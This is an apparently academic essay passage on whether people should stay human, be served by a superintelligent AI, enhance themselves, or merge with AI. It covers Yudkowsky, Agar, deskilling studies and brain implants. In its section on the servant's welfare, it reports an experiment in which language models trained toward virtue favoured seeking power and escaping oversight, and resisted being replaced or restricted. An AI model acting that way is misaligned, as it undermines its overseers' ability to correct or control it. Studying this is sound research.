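The first reader to respond to *Amputation of Destiny* raised the most awkward objection. Among six billion people, at least one will be suited to advancing "really really fast". That person will become a Mind while everyone else is still at the beginning, so the rest will still be overshadowed, by someone who used to be human like them.

Yudkowsky had thought of this and offered two solutions. The guardian could separate people who grow too fast from everyone else. Or it could run them more slowly, so that they still enjoy as many stages of growth as they like but, measured in outside time, gain ability no faster than others. Another reader pointed out that people care how fast they run, and that different speeds would divide society into groups that can hardly talk to each other. The reader who raised the original objection thought it an odd moral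 stance to limit one person's intelligence because others weren't ready for it. If Ines is eager to grow quickly, the argument that was meant to support her growth is now a reason to limit it. The guardian also can't retire early, because only something more capable than the fastest grower could enforce the limit.

Other readers didn't see what they would lose. One wrote that he would never be the main character anyway, "so why should I care?" Most people could say the same, since they already share the world with others who are cleverer, richer and more famous. *31 Laws of Fun* counts this as a problem in itself. Our ancestors lived in bands of around fifty, where a person had a fair chance of being the best at something, while people today compare themselves with billions. If this comparison is what hurts, smaller communities might help as much as removing the Minds would. One reader suggested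 creating many new people who care little for status, so that everyone alive now could stand out among them. That would mean creating people to serve as an audience, the kind of irreversible act *Can't Unbirth a Child* warns against.

None of this touches the complaint about control. Someone with no interest in fame may still want her decisions to count for something.

One defender of the Culture argued that human beings do need the Minds, because people hungry for power have brought down civilisation after civilisation and only something like a Mind can protect everyone else from them. Yudkowsky's guardian could provide this protection through its rules, for example by making conquest impossible. But the guardian has a second reason to stay, because the danger increases as people become more intelligent, and an enhanced tyrant would be far more capable than any in history.

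The economist Robin Hanson saw little reason to think that most people shared Yudkowsky's intuitions, and wanted arguments that engaged with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that when the question is what people ultimately value, he could do little more than describe scenes that bring out the preference. So the argument works only for people who find that they share the preference after picturing Narnia and the Culture.

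Even people's distaste for life among greater minds may be a poor guide to whether that life would be bad. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky himself predicts that a good future would shock people of today, much as the present would amaze, disgust and frighten Benjamin Franklin, partly because the world has improved since his time. The distaste could be a similar reaction. Yudkowsky adds that shock isn't evidence that a change is good, either.

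The complaint about control is stronger because it doesn't rest only on distaste. People can say what they lose when an outcome no longer depends on them. But this complaint supports a restrained guardian more directly than it supports growth. If the AI keeps to its few rules, Ines can run her own life with the brain she has. To argue for growth, Yudkowsky has to add either that becoming stronger is good in itself, which he finds obvious, or that somebody must become wise enough to make the decisions the guardian leaves open.

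### What people would owe the servant

So far we have treated the servant as a piece of equipment. If the servant is a person, the first offer looks different, because Ines would be living on the labour of somebody who may have had no say in it.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn argue in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (2026) that a superintelligent servant would probably be badly off. They draw on Aristotelian virtue ethics, which holds that a rational being flourishes by developing its particular abilities in projects of its own. Such a being also needs a sense of its own worth and will rightly resist arbitrary interference. Building an AI with moral status to be subordinate therefore damages its chance of a good life, but encouraging it to flourish means that people lose some of their control over it.

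They tested the second half of this on current language models. They wrote one set of principles for a virtuous agent, another for a subordinate agent, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", and a third for a generally helpful and harmless assistant. They then trained models on answers revised to fit each set. The virtuous models agreed more often with statements about seeking power, improving themselves or escaping oversight. In simulated office jobs, they also resisted more when they learned of plans to replace or restrict them. The subordinate models resisted least but were the most willing to help users with harmful requests.

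Some of this is unsurprising, since the principles for the virtuous agent explicitly include autonomy and self-worth. The more significant result is that the difference appeared even when the training covered only ordinary misuse, such as theft and weapons, and never mentioned oversight or power. The experiments can't show that any of these models has well-being that could be damaged, so that part of the case rests on philosophical argument.

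The result about harmful requests matters to Ines, whose AI reliably does what is good for people. An AI that merely obeyed would not do this, because sooner or later somebody would ask it for something terrible. Her servant must be able to judge requests and refuse them, which makes it more like the virtuous models and so more like the kind of being that subordination would harm. If its makers leave it free to pursue its own projects, she will live as people in the Culture do, alongside greater minds with projects of their own. Del Pinal and colleagues write that virtuous superintelligences might let people flourish in domains suited to human abilities, but that whether people went on flourishing "would not be entirely up to us".

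The makers might build a servant that enjoys serving and wants nothing else. On a hedonist or desire theory of well-being, such a servant may lack nothing, and Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that these theories are furthest from their own assumptions. Yudkowsky gives a reason for unease in *Can't Unbirth a Child*. He imagines crosses between humans and chimpanzees that are people, though rather dull ones, and want to stay as they are. They would have every right to do so, but their makers would have decided, out of ignorance, how limited their lives would be. A contented servant might be in the same position, even with a far greater mind.

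Making the guardian non-sentient is meant to avoid all this, but it may not. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that an artificial agent built on a language model could have well-being without being conscious, though they don't claim to have proved that any does. *On the moral patiency of non sentient beings*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and treats agency and values as more fundamental than consciousness. On that view, an agent with goals, such as a guardian that pursues people's considered wishes across a whole civilisation, may deserve consideration even if it feels nothing.

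If experience is necessary for having interests, as some people think, this objection does not threaten Yudkowsky's plan. If it is not necessary, even the plan's safeguards become troubling. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to shut itself down in an orderly way if it found that people, on reflection, would rather not have it. That is a sensible precaution if the AI has no interests, but if it does, its makers would have designed it to end its life when people did not want it.

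## The argument that a human life served by AI is good enough

Ines could turn down the second offer because she thinks a larger mind wouldn't improve her life. Whether she is right depends on what makes a life go well. She could also grant that superintelligent lives are better than human ones and still deny that she has any reason to lead one, much as people admire great explorers without wanting to cross Antarctica. The idea that a better life might still be a bad choice for her comes mainly from Agar, who defended it in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014).

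### Pleasure, desire and the list

The case for staying human is easiest to make under hedonism. Even if human brains limit how much pleasure people can feel, a hedonist could solve this with a brain that feels more pleasure, and that brain wouldn't need to think any faster.

Hedonism sets too low a standard for serving a person well. Zepf and Colley (2025), in *Human Authenticity and Flourishing in an AI-Driven World*, imagine a day in the life of Edmund, a contented man in 2035. AI systems choose his breakfast, order his groceries and time his walk to the traffic lights. His wife smiles at him over his tea, and his children send him loving messages at work. At dinner he remembers that his wife died long ago and that his children despise him. The AI had made up the messages and the woman at the table to comfort him. A hedonist would say that Edmund's day went well until dinner, but most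 people would say that the AI had served him badly all day.

A desire theorist can explain why. Edmund wanted his wife and his children's love, and he got only the feeling of having them. Ines's AI wouldn't deceive her like this, and most of what a fifty-year-old schoolteacher is likely to want, such as health, time with her husband and pupils who do well, doesn't require a greater mind. But people also have desires about their desires. *Positive Alignment* includes these in its account of desire theories, and notes that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. If Ines wishes she were more curious, a good servant can help her become so. If she most wants to understand everything, she can get that only by growing. Under desire theories, the better choice therefore depends on what a person wants, and for most people it is probably to stay as they are, at least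 to begin with.

An objective list names the things that are good for people but doesn't specify how much of each a life needs. If more understanding always makes a life better, a superintelligent life is far better in that respect. If a good life needs only a fair share of understanding, friendship and achievement, plenty of people have had one without any AI, and Ines could have one with much less illness and worry. The second reading fits better with how people judge each other's lives, since hardly anyone thinks a physicist's life goes better than a nurse's just because the physicist understands more.

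*Positive Alignment* describes a fourth family, perfectionist theories, on which people flourish by exercising characteristic human capacities well, including courage, compassion and practical wisdom. Perfectionism suits Ines as she is, because its standard is a human one. But service could harm her more under perfectionism than under the other theories, because any capacity the AI exercises in her place doesn't count toward her flourishing.

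### Agar's two ideals

Agar counts a technology as an enhancement if it moves a capacity beyond the normal human range, and he asks whether the change is good for the person who undergoes it. Danaher explains in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) that Agar's answer relies on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. A successful chess player may win prize money, an external good that results from her success. She also has goods internal to chess, such as planning an attack or thinking her way through an endgame, which she can get only by playing.

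On what Agar calls the objective ideal, the more an enhancement increases a capacity, the better it is for the person. Each further step may help less than the last, but none makes her worse off. Agar finds this attitude in the transhumanists Ray Kurzweil and Max More, and suggests that they value capacities mainly for the external goods they bring. The anthropocentric ideal measures enhancements by human standards and takes account of internal goods, so a hundred extra IQ points might improve someone's life while five hundred might make it worse. According to McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, Agar judges an enhancement by the balance of external and internal goods that the resulting capacity yields. He doesn't regard one ideal as right and the other as wrong.

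Agar uses simulation theory to explain why internal goods would decline. The theory holds that people understand what others do by running through a similar mental process themselves. Anyone who has kicked a ball can get some sense of what the footballer Lionel Messi experiences. Nobody can do this for a robotic super-Messi, so people would find less to value in his goals. This explains why human spectators might lose interest, but the super-players could presumably still simulate each other.

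Agar's chess example is more persuasive because it concerns the player. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, held 700,000 games in its memory and evaluated 200 million positions a second. Someone with a brain chip that did the same could play Deep Blue on equal terms, but they would miss the experience Kasparov had of developing his talent over the years. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that such players would still have room for ingenuity unless the chip held every possible game, and agrees with Bostrom that greater minds could find harder problems.

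Agar accepts that radically enhanced scientists would cure diseases, but Ines's AI supplies the cures whichever offer she takes. The external goods are therefore the same either way, so her choice depends on the internal goods, which Agar thinks radical enhancement damages. McBain reads Agar as saying that people should sometimes accept the external goods of radical enhancement, but that it doesn't follow that they should enhance themselves to get them.

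Agar endorses moderate enhancement, which would still let Ines have an excellent memory and a good ear for music. But McBain complains that Agar never makes clear where moderate enhancement stops.

### Pod people

Agar includes the love of Jane Austen's novels among the things that depend on human-level capacities, since readers value the novels for what they learn about human beings. A superintelligent Ines could no doubt recite *Emma* and explain every joke in it, but she might care no more about its heroine's mistakes than she now cares about the quarrels of mice. In *Book review*, a discussion of *Humanity's End*, Bronstein (2010) shares Agar's doubt that posthumans would still enjoy human pleasures. She points out that chimpanzees are our close relatives, yet few people take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair.

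Agar concludes that values can be relative to a species, and illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people" who have no emotions and want above all to convert everyone else. Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar sees nothing objectively bad about being a pod person. Pod people are satisfied, and glad to be rid of their feelings. But Agar also holds that a human being would make a mistake by becoming one, even if she knew that she would be glad afterwards. He takes the same view of posthumans and chimpanzees. He considers neither inferior to people, but thinks that, given what he values, becoming either would be imprudent for him. He can therefore agree with Bostrom that some posthuman lives would be splendid and still advise Ines against choosing one.

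Ines's first offer includes health for as long as she likes, so it isn't quite the life Agar recommends. In *Truly Human Enhancement* he doubts that human memory could connect the parts of such a long life, and he fears that people with centuries ahead of them would give up exotic travel and fast cars as too dangerous. The Notre Dame reviewer answers that young people already risk most of their lives for excitement. Agar says his argument about the threat to human identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. Ines can therefore probably accept the extra centuries without giving up the rest of his case.

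### Whether this is only attachment

The Notre Dame reviewer suspects that Agar has merely described how people feel about losing what they are used to. Romans who feared that Christians would let the barbarians in also saw a threat to their fundamental values, as did white segregationists in the American South who thought racial integration would destroy their way of life.

Davies thinks Agar's argument gets its force from attachment, and that species has little to do with it. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are entirely human, but she still has reason to resist becoming one. But someone deeply troubled by their emotions might not lose much by joining the pod people. On this version of the argument, Ines should ask which of the things she loves would survive the change, and needn't ask whether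 they are typically human.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen considered whether attachment is a good reason, and held that people have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with a better one. They shouldn't, for instance, destroy a beautiful statue to make a finer one from the pieces. He allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh this reason. Davies finds the idea most convincing for close relationships. A loyal friend doesn't leave because someone else offers more of the same good qualities, and a husband who could find better companionship elsewhere usually still wants it from his wife.

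Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, consider whether people can be partial to humanity as a whole in this way, or whether such partiality would be a prejudice like racism. They use the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account, which holds that partiality is reasonable when people share a history that has produced something good. A former SS soldier has no good reason to favour his old comrades, because what they share is evil. The segregationist fails the same test, while Ines's marriage easily passes it. Pugh and colleagues conclude that even the strongest form of the argument doesn't establish everything that opponents of enhancement want it to. But the opponents they have in mind want to restrict or ban enhancement, whereas Ines needs only a reason that makes it sensible for her to refuse it.

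How much a person would lose by enhancing her mind is less certain. Agar imagines a woman who enhances while her husband doesn't. Their shared interests come to bore her, and he becomes something like a child to her. If they both enhance, Agar expects them to grow apart as their interests change. Davies sees no reason to expect that. Someone who loves Bach might move on to music that nobody can now imagine, but she would probably still love music, and so might her husband. Even if only one of them changes, they need not lose everything, since dementia can transform a marriage without destroying its value. Davies still thinks Agar's worry should make many people hesitate. His replies are also more convincing for moderate gaps in intelligence, because no marriage has been tested by a gap as large as the one between a person and a mouse.

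Ines might be content only because she doesn't know what she is missing. An honest servant can protect her from false beliefs about her own life, like Edmund's, but it can't show her what it is like to think thoughts that don't fit in a human brain. Yet her contentment would be no better evidence that she had chosen well if she took the second offer. McBain points out that a person who has gone through such a change may no longer be able to see that it was a mistake, and the pod people are all perfectly satisfied with theirs.

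### Depending on others

Some people will find the first offer undignified, however pleasant it is, because they think an adult shouldn't rely on somebody else for everything. MacIntyre argued against this ideal of independence in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He complained that moral philosophers usually write as if healthy adults were the normal case and the sick, disabled and old were a separate group. But everyone starts life helpless, most people need care at the end, and many are ill or disabled at some point in between. Even the ability to think for oneself comes from years of other people's care. MacIntyre therefore considered it a virtue to acknowledge one's dependence. Eva Feder Kittay has made a similar argument, drawing on her life with a severely disabled daughter. She works in the ethics of care, which puts caring relationships at the centre of morality.

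Ines already relies on farmers, surgeons and power engineers whose work she couldn't do. If relying on them doesn't spoil her life, then relying on an AI can't spoil it just because it is reliance.

MacIntyre attached conditions, however. He thought people flourish in networks of giving and receiving, and an AI that needs nothing has nothing to receive from Ines. This may matter less than it seems, because people seldom repay those who looked after them and usually pass the care on to someone else, such as their children. Ines can do that too, as long as the AI leaves some of the caring to her. MacIntyre also thought that good care helps people become, as far as possible, independent reasoners who can judge what is good for them and act on it. If the AI's care made Ines less able to do this, it would be bad care by his standard, even if she were comfortable.

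### Whether service wears abilities away

The best-known evidence that AI help can weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it on some days but not others. The study compared only examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The drop (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for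 the patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less attentive without it. But the clinics also carried out almost twice as many examinations in the later period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they may have been hurrying more. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients were assigned at random to examinations with or without the AI. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is lower than their unaided rate before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, or the later patients could have had fewer adenomas.

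Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted polyps of at least five millimetres, a less well-tested measure than adenomas. The experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, then returned to about their starting level.

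Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors still used the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less likely. One centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors kept using it, as the Poles did, and their unaided detection rate did not fall. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss. The Polish result may well be real, but none of these studies shows a lasting decline.

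Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. Some volunteers had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers took it away without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. In the first experiment, the people who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these problems, against 74 percent for the rest, and skipped more of them. The method probably exaggerated the gap, because the researchers dropped volunteers who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant could help weak volunteers solve enough to stay in. In the second experiment, the researchers instead selected participants with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77. The difference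 in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those who had it said they mostly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had an assistant. The volunteers chose how to use it, so getting answers may not have caused the difference, although the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes and nobody earned more for being right, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of help.

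Ines's AI won't disappear without warning, so forgetting how to add fractions may never harm her, just as patients will stop needing sharp-eyed doctors once a machine can find every adenoma by itself. But she does lose something if she forgets how to follow Austen's irony, comfort a friend or work out what she wants, because the value of these abilities lies in using them. These activities provide the internal goods that gave her a reason to stay human. If she lets the AI take them over, she will have turned down the larger mind for activities she no longer does.

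A servant that looks after her good should try to prevent this, and *Positive Alignment* describes how an AI might do so. The paper, some of whose contributors work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers have concentrated on stopping AI from doing harm and should also train it to help people flourish. It proposes "scaffolded autonomy", in which the AI acts like a good doctor or lawyer, who knows far more than the client but leaves the final choice to them. Developers would need tests of whether people thrive over the long run, and very few exist so far. There is some evidence that the style of help matters. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which school pupils who practised mathematics with an AI did worse afterwards without it, though a version designed to tutor them partly prevented the harm.

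An AI that holds back answers for someone's own good risks becoming paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* addresses this by having people consent to the system holding them to their own longer-term goals, while those who only want their instructions carried out could choose that instead. Ines could tell her AI on the first day to give her hints before answers, and to keep doing so when she got impatient. But she would have to want this enough to ask for it, and most of the volunteers in the fractions experiment, who could use the assistant however they liked, just took the answers.

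## The proposal to merge with AI

Ines may dislike both offers, since she could lose the things she loves by becoming superintelligent, and being served would leave her beside a far greater mind. Supporters of merging think she can avoid both problems by joining her brain to the AI, so that its abilities become her own. The AI could not replace her or leave her behind, because she would be part of it.

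### From amplified minds to "the merge"

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed an early version of the idea in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He is best known for predicting that machines would soon surpass human intelligence, but he also wanted to amplify human intelligence. He thought that linking people ever more closely to computers might be an easier way to create superhuman minds than building a machine that thought by itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further in a 2012 interview with Qualcomm, saying that people were already merging with intelligent machines and that their non-biological part would become a billion times greater than their biological part.

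Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, partly because he feared that AI would otherwise make people obsolete. In *The Merge*, a 2017 essay written while he was helping to run OpenAI, Sam Altman argued that the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He wrote that it could continue through electrodes in the brain or close friendships with chatbots. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, and it would be better for them to form one team. Otherwise, humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for AI, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

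Musk and Altman both worry about rivalry, but Ines's AI wants her to do well whether or not she joins it, so their arguments give her little reason to merge. Alex Blania, who founded Merge Labs with Altman and others, gives a reason that fits her case better. He told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* (2026), that people need a way to use very capable AI to imagine more and understand things better, and so widen their own experience of the world. A servant can't do this for Ines by thinking in her place.

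### In the hand, in the mind and in the head

People can be joined to AI to different degrees. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish tools from enhancements. A tool such as a calculator helps someone get the right answer by doing the mathematics for them, so it doesn't make them better at mathematics. An enhancement changes how the person functions. They use "intellectual augmentation" to cover both, meaning anything that improves someone's decisions or mental performance. They expect that most AI advisers in the near future will augment people without enhancing them. Ines's first offer would give her an extremely good adviser of this kind.

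A tool might also become part of someone's mind while staying outside their head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in 1998 using the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as his friend Inga relies on her memory. Clark later set conditions for counting a tool as part of someone's mind. The person must reliably have it at hand and normally use it, have easy access to its information, and accept that information more or less automatically. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, point out that this affects whether Otto is still independent. If the notebook is part of his own thinking, he isn't relying on anything outside himself when he uses it. By Clark's conditions, Ines could merge with her AI without surgery, but many philosophers reject the idea of an extended mind.

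Most people who talk about merging mean a closer union, in which AI circuits do some of the thinking inside the head. An implant alone doesn't achieve this. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) compares an ordinary brain-computer interface to having a calculator in the head, which is not much better than having one in the hand. If Ines thinks "7 + 5" and "12" appears in her mind, she has used a convenient tool. For a merger, the circuits would have to take part in how she notices, remembers and weighs things.

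Erler and Müller think the case for "a genuine fusion" with AI will grow stronger as AI overtakes people at more tasks, including moral deliberation. They don't object to someone leaving his retirement savings to an AI adviser because he finds investing dull. But they think someone who hands over his serious moral choices, and can only repeat the adviser's reasons, has failed to develop an important part of himself. Fusion is supposed to prevent this by making the adviser's reasoning his own.

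### What brain implants do now

Current brain–computer interfaces record brain activity, and software turns it into words or movements on a screen. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles, who was paralysed and could no longer speak clearly. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, kept a full-time job, and communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. According to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, earlier speech implants had reached 62 and 78 words a minute in tests, compared with 36 for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation.

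Fewer than 100 people worldwide had such implants in 2025, according to The Debrief. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by November. That month the company announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, which could provide the evidence it needs to sell the still-experimental implant, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

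Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. It has raised $252 million to develop an interface that would use ultrasound to read activity across large parts of the brain, helped by proteins that make neurons easier to detect. This could reach far more of the brain than electrodes do, without pushing anything into the tissue. But Core Memory reports that most of the technology does not yet exist in a form that could go into a medical device, and Blania expects the work to take many years.

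None of this is the kind of merger that would interest Ines. Speech implants send no stimulation back to the user, according to the 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Their AI works out which words the user is trying to say. This gives a paralysed person back an ability most people already have, which matters far more to him than help with calculation would, but the AI doesn't think along with him.

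### Ten bits per second

Musk expects the connection between brain and computer to become far faster. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* episode in 2024, he spoke of reaching 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. (One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) The reasoning is that people think faster than they can type or speak, so a fast enough connection would let them keep pace with machines.

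The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected evidence that makes this doubtful. They estimated how much information people handle when they type, move, perceive and remember, and usually got about 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts only differences that affect the outcome of the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. English carries roughly one bit per character, so at five characters a word, the man with ALS was producing a little under 5 bits per second, and ordinary conversation comes to about 13. A channel of a million bits per second would have about 100,000 times the capacity that anyone has been shown to use deliberately.

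Jiang uses a Rubik's cube to explain why such rich behaviour needs so little information. A skilled solver makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn or which learned sequence to start. Trained movements, the spinal cord, touch and the cube's own mechanism handle the rest. More electrodes could detect those decisions more reliably, but they wouldn't make the solver decide any faster. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone talking through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might communicate about as fast as someone on the phone.

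Neuralink's results fit this so far. Its first user reached 9.51 bits per second with a cursor in 2024, when only 15 percent of his electrodes were working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Paradromics, a rival company, measured more than 200 bits per second through its device before its clinical trials, so the figure reflects how much data the device can carry and is little evidence of how quickly a person can decide what to say.

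The estimate has limits, which Jiang acknowledges. It comes from people using ordinary bodies, and nobody knows whether the brain forms plans or meanings faster than the body can express them. It also measures only what people do on purpose. The two halves of Ines's brain constantly exchange signals without her choosing them, and AI circuits connected in the same way could do the same. So the 10-bit estimate is a strong objection to merging through a channel that carries a person's decisions, but a much weaker one to building AI into the brain itself. The second kind of merger would be far harder. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would mean rewiring every section of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still one's own.

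### When the AI does nearly all the thinking

Suppose Ines's AI can do the rewiring. It adds circuits that at first do 1 percent of the joint system's thinking, later half, and eventually 99.99 percent, which leaves 0.01 percent for her brain. On Kurzweil's forecast, her brain's share would be about a hundred thousand times smaller still. We could describe the result as Ines with a vastly larger mind, or as a superintelligence with her brain attached.

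The percentages don't determine which description is right. Most of what her brain does today, such as keeping her balance or turning light into a picture of the room, happens without her awareness, and we don't conclude that she is a passenger in her own head. A circuit that did only 1 percent of the thinking could still take over her life if it determined all her goals.

Two versions of her, both at 99.99 percent, might write identical reviews of a concert even though only one of them has grown. That one hears every line of an immensely complicated piece at once and can tell why the ending surprised her. The other is served from within. She hears about as much as before, while the added circuits analyse the music and send her a glow of pleasure and the thought that it was profound.

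A test of control may not tell them apart. If Ines decides to spend a year on astronomy, the whole system should turn to astronomy, since otherwise something else would be running her life. But a good servant would obey her too, so the second concertgoer might have just as much control as the first. It's also unclear whose decision should count. If Ines is only her original brain, then nothing the larger mind decides can be her decision, and she can't grow by merging. If the added circuits count as part of her, they can pass the test by obeying themselves. We would want to know whether the whole system still acts on the things she cares about, which raises the problem of value drift.

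She endorses a thought when she accepts it as her own. Jiang argues that brain activity detected by an implant counts as something the person has said only once they have selected and confirmed it. A word can be active in the brain because the person is reading it silently, or is considering it and about to reject it. It can even come from someone else. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing speech can falsely activate an interface. The man in Card and colleagues' study therefore rated each sentence after the system produced it. About 53 percent were exactly right, and he corrected another 13 percent himself.

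He could do this because he knew what he had been trying to say. When the added circuits give Ines an idea she could never have had alone, she has nothing to compare it with. She would also have too many ideas to check individually, so she would have to approve summaries or let most of them through. To meet Clark's conditions, it seems she should let them through, since he counts a resource as part of the mind only if the person accepts what it provides more or less automatically. But automatic acceptance is also what is wrong with the position of the man who repeats his moral adviser's reasons. People trust their memories without checking them, but they can come to doubt a memory when it conflicts with something else they know. Ines would need to be able to doubt the new circuits in the same way.

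The circuits themselves could also produce her agreement. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that future interfaces will rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. This would help a paralysed person order lunch. But an AI that completes half-formed intentions inside someone's head might settle what she wants before she has worked it out, and she might feel that she had wanted it all along. An honest AI would try not to do this, but it would sometimes have to guess, and she might not notice when it did.

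Conscious access comes closest to distinguishing the two concertgoers. Ines has it if she experiences the thinking and can follow its reasons, and lacks it if she only receives the conclusions. She doesn't have to observe every step, because people don't know how they recognise a face. But when people work through a proof, they grasp why one line follows from another, and a merged Ines should grasp the harder proof in the same way. Understanding and appreciation were also the best reasons for her to grow rather than be served, and she gains neither if they occur only in the circuits.

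A merger can count as growth only if Ines's conscious mind grows too, and nobody knows whether AI circuits can be conscious. Turner and Schneider describe a test, devised by Schneider, in which surgeons would put a chip in place of a small part of a patient's brain that supports consciousness. If some aspect of experience disappeared, the patient should be able to report it. The test may not be decisive, because a chip that perfectly copied the old tissue's outputs might produce the same reports whether or not the experience remained. Even if the circuits were conscious, their experience might belong to a second mind in the same skull, in which case Ines would not have become more intelligent.

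### Merging without ending the person

Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. One product gives the customer the calculating ability of a savant, and another gives them the meditative states of a Zen master. The most ambitious, called Merge, gradually augments all the customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years. The customer may not survive this process, a doubt Schneider also raised about her technophile.

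Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and Turner and Schneider don't think anyone should risk their life on one theory. They advise people to treat the survival of consciousness and the survival of the person as separate questions, because the being that results from the procedure could be conscious without being the original customer. They also want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about identity to buyers, just as drug makers must disclose medical risks. Their main practical advice is to add to the brain without replacing any of it, and to preserve the continuity of memories and personality. This would protect the customer whether people are essentially their brains or their psychology, though Turner and Schneider warn that a sufficiently radical addition might still end the person's existence.

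Their discussion of memory suggests another condition. On the narrative theory of identity, the story a person constructs about her life partly makes her who she is. Devices that record someone's days can already arrange the recordings into a story, so that an autobiography starts to become a biography. A merged Ines could remember every year since childhood perfectly. But if the added circuits also interpreted those years for her, she might have lost something the theory considers essential to being her.

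The advice to leave the brain intact is sensible, but it makes the growing-share problem worse. If Ines followed it at 99.99 percent, her old brain would remain unchanged beside a mind thousands of times larger. That arrangement is the safest for her survival, but also the most likely to leave her served from within. For her to share in the larger mind's thinking, her brain would have to change a great deal, and each change would renew the doubt about whether she was still there.

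### Still behind the machines

Merging may also fail to achieve Musk's goal of letting people keep up with AI. Astral Codex Ten compares merged people to the teams of grandmasters and chess programs that could defeat programs playing alone for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. These teams no longer can, because the human adds nothing. There may be a similar period in which merged people outperform AI in general, but according to the essay, it will probably end long before anyone knows how to merge. Merging would then only leave people slightly less far behind. The essay also suggests that few people would want to merge, comparing it to having swords and guns implanted in their arms, which surgeons could already do but which has always been a terrible idea.

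The slowness of the human brain makes the objection stronger. If the joint system waits for Ines's brain to approve its important decisions, a pure AI will act sooner. If it doesn't wait, it can act as fast as the pure AI, but she contributes less and less to what it does.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to merge in order to compete, or who hopes, as Chalmers does, to live as an equal among greater minds. Ines doesn't have to compete with anyone. She might be glad to follow the AI's thoughts long after it had them, just as a chess player can enjoy finally seeing why a program made a move it found without her help. To catch up completely, she would probably have to give up the slow biological part and become an upload, without the intact brain that Turner and Schneider advise her to keep.

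## Whether an upload enhanced beyond human level is the same person

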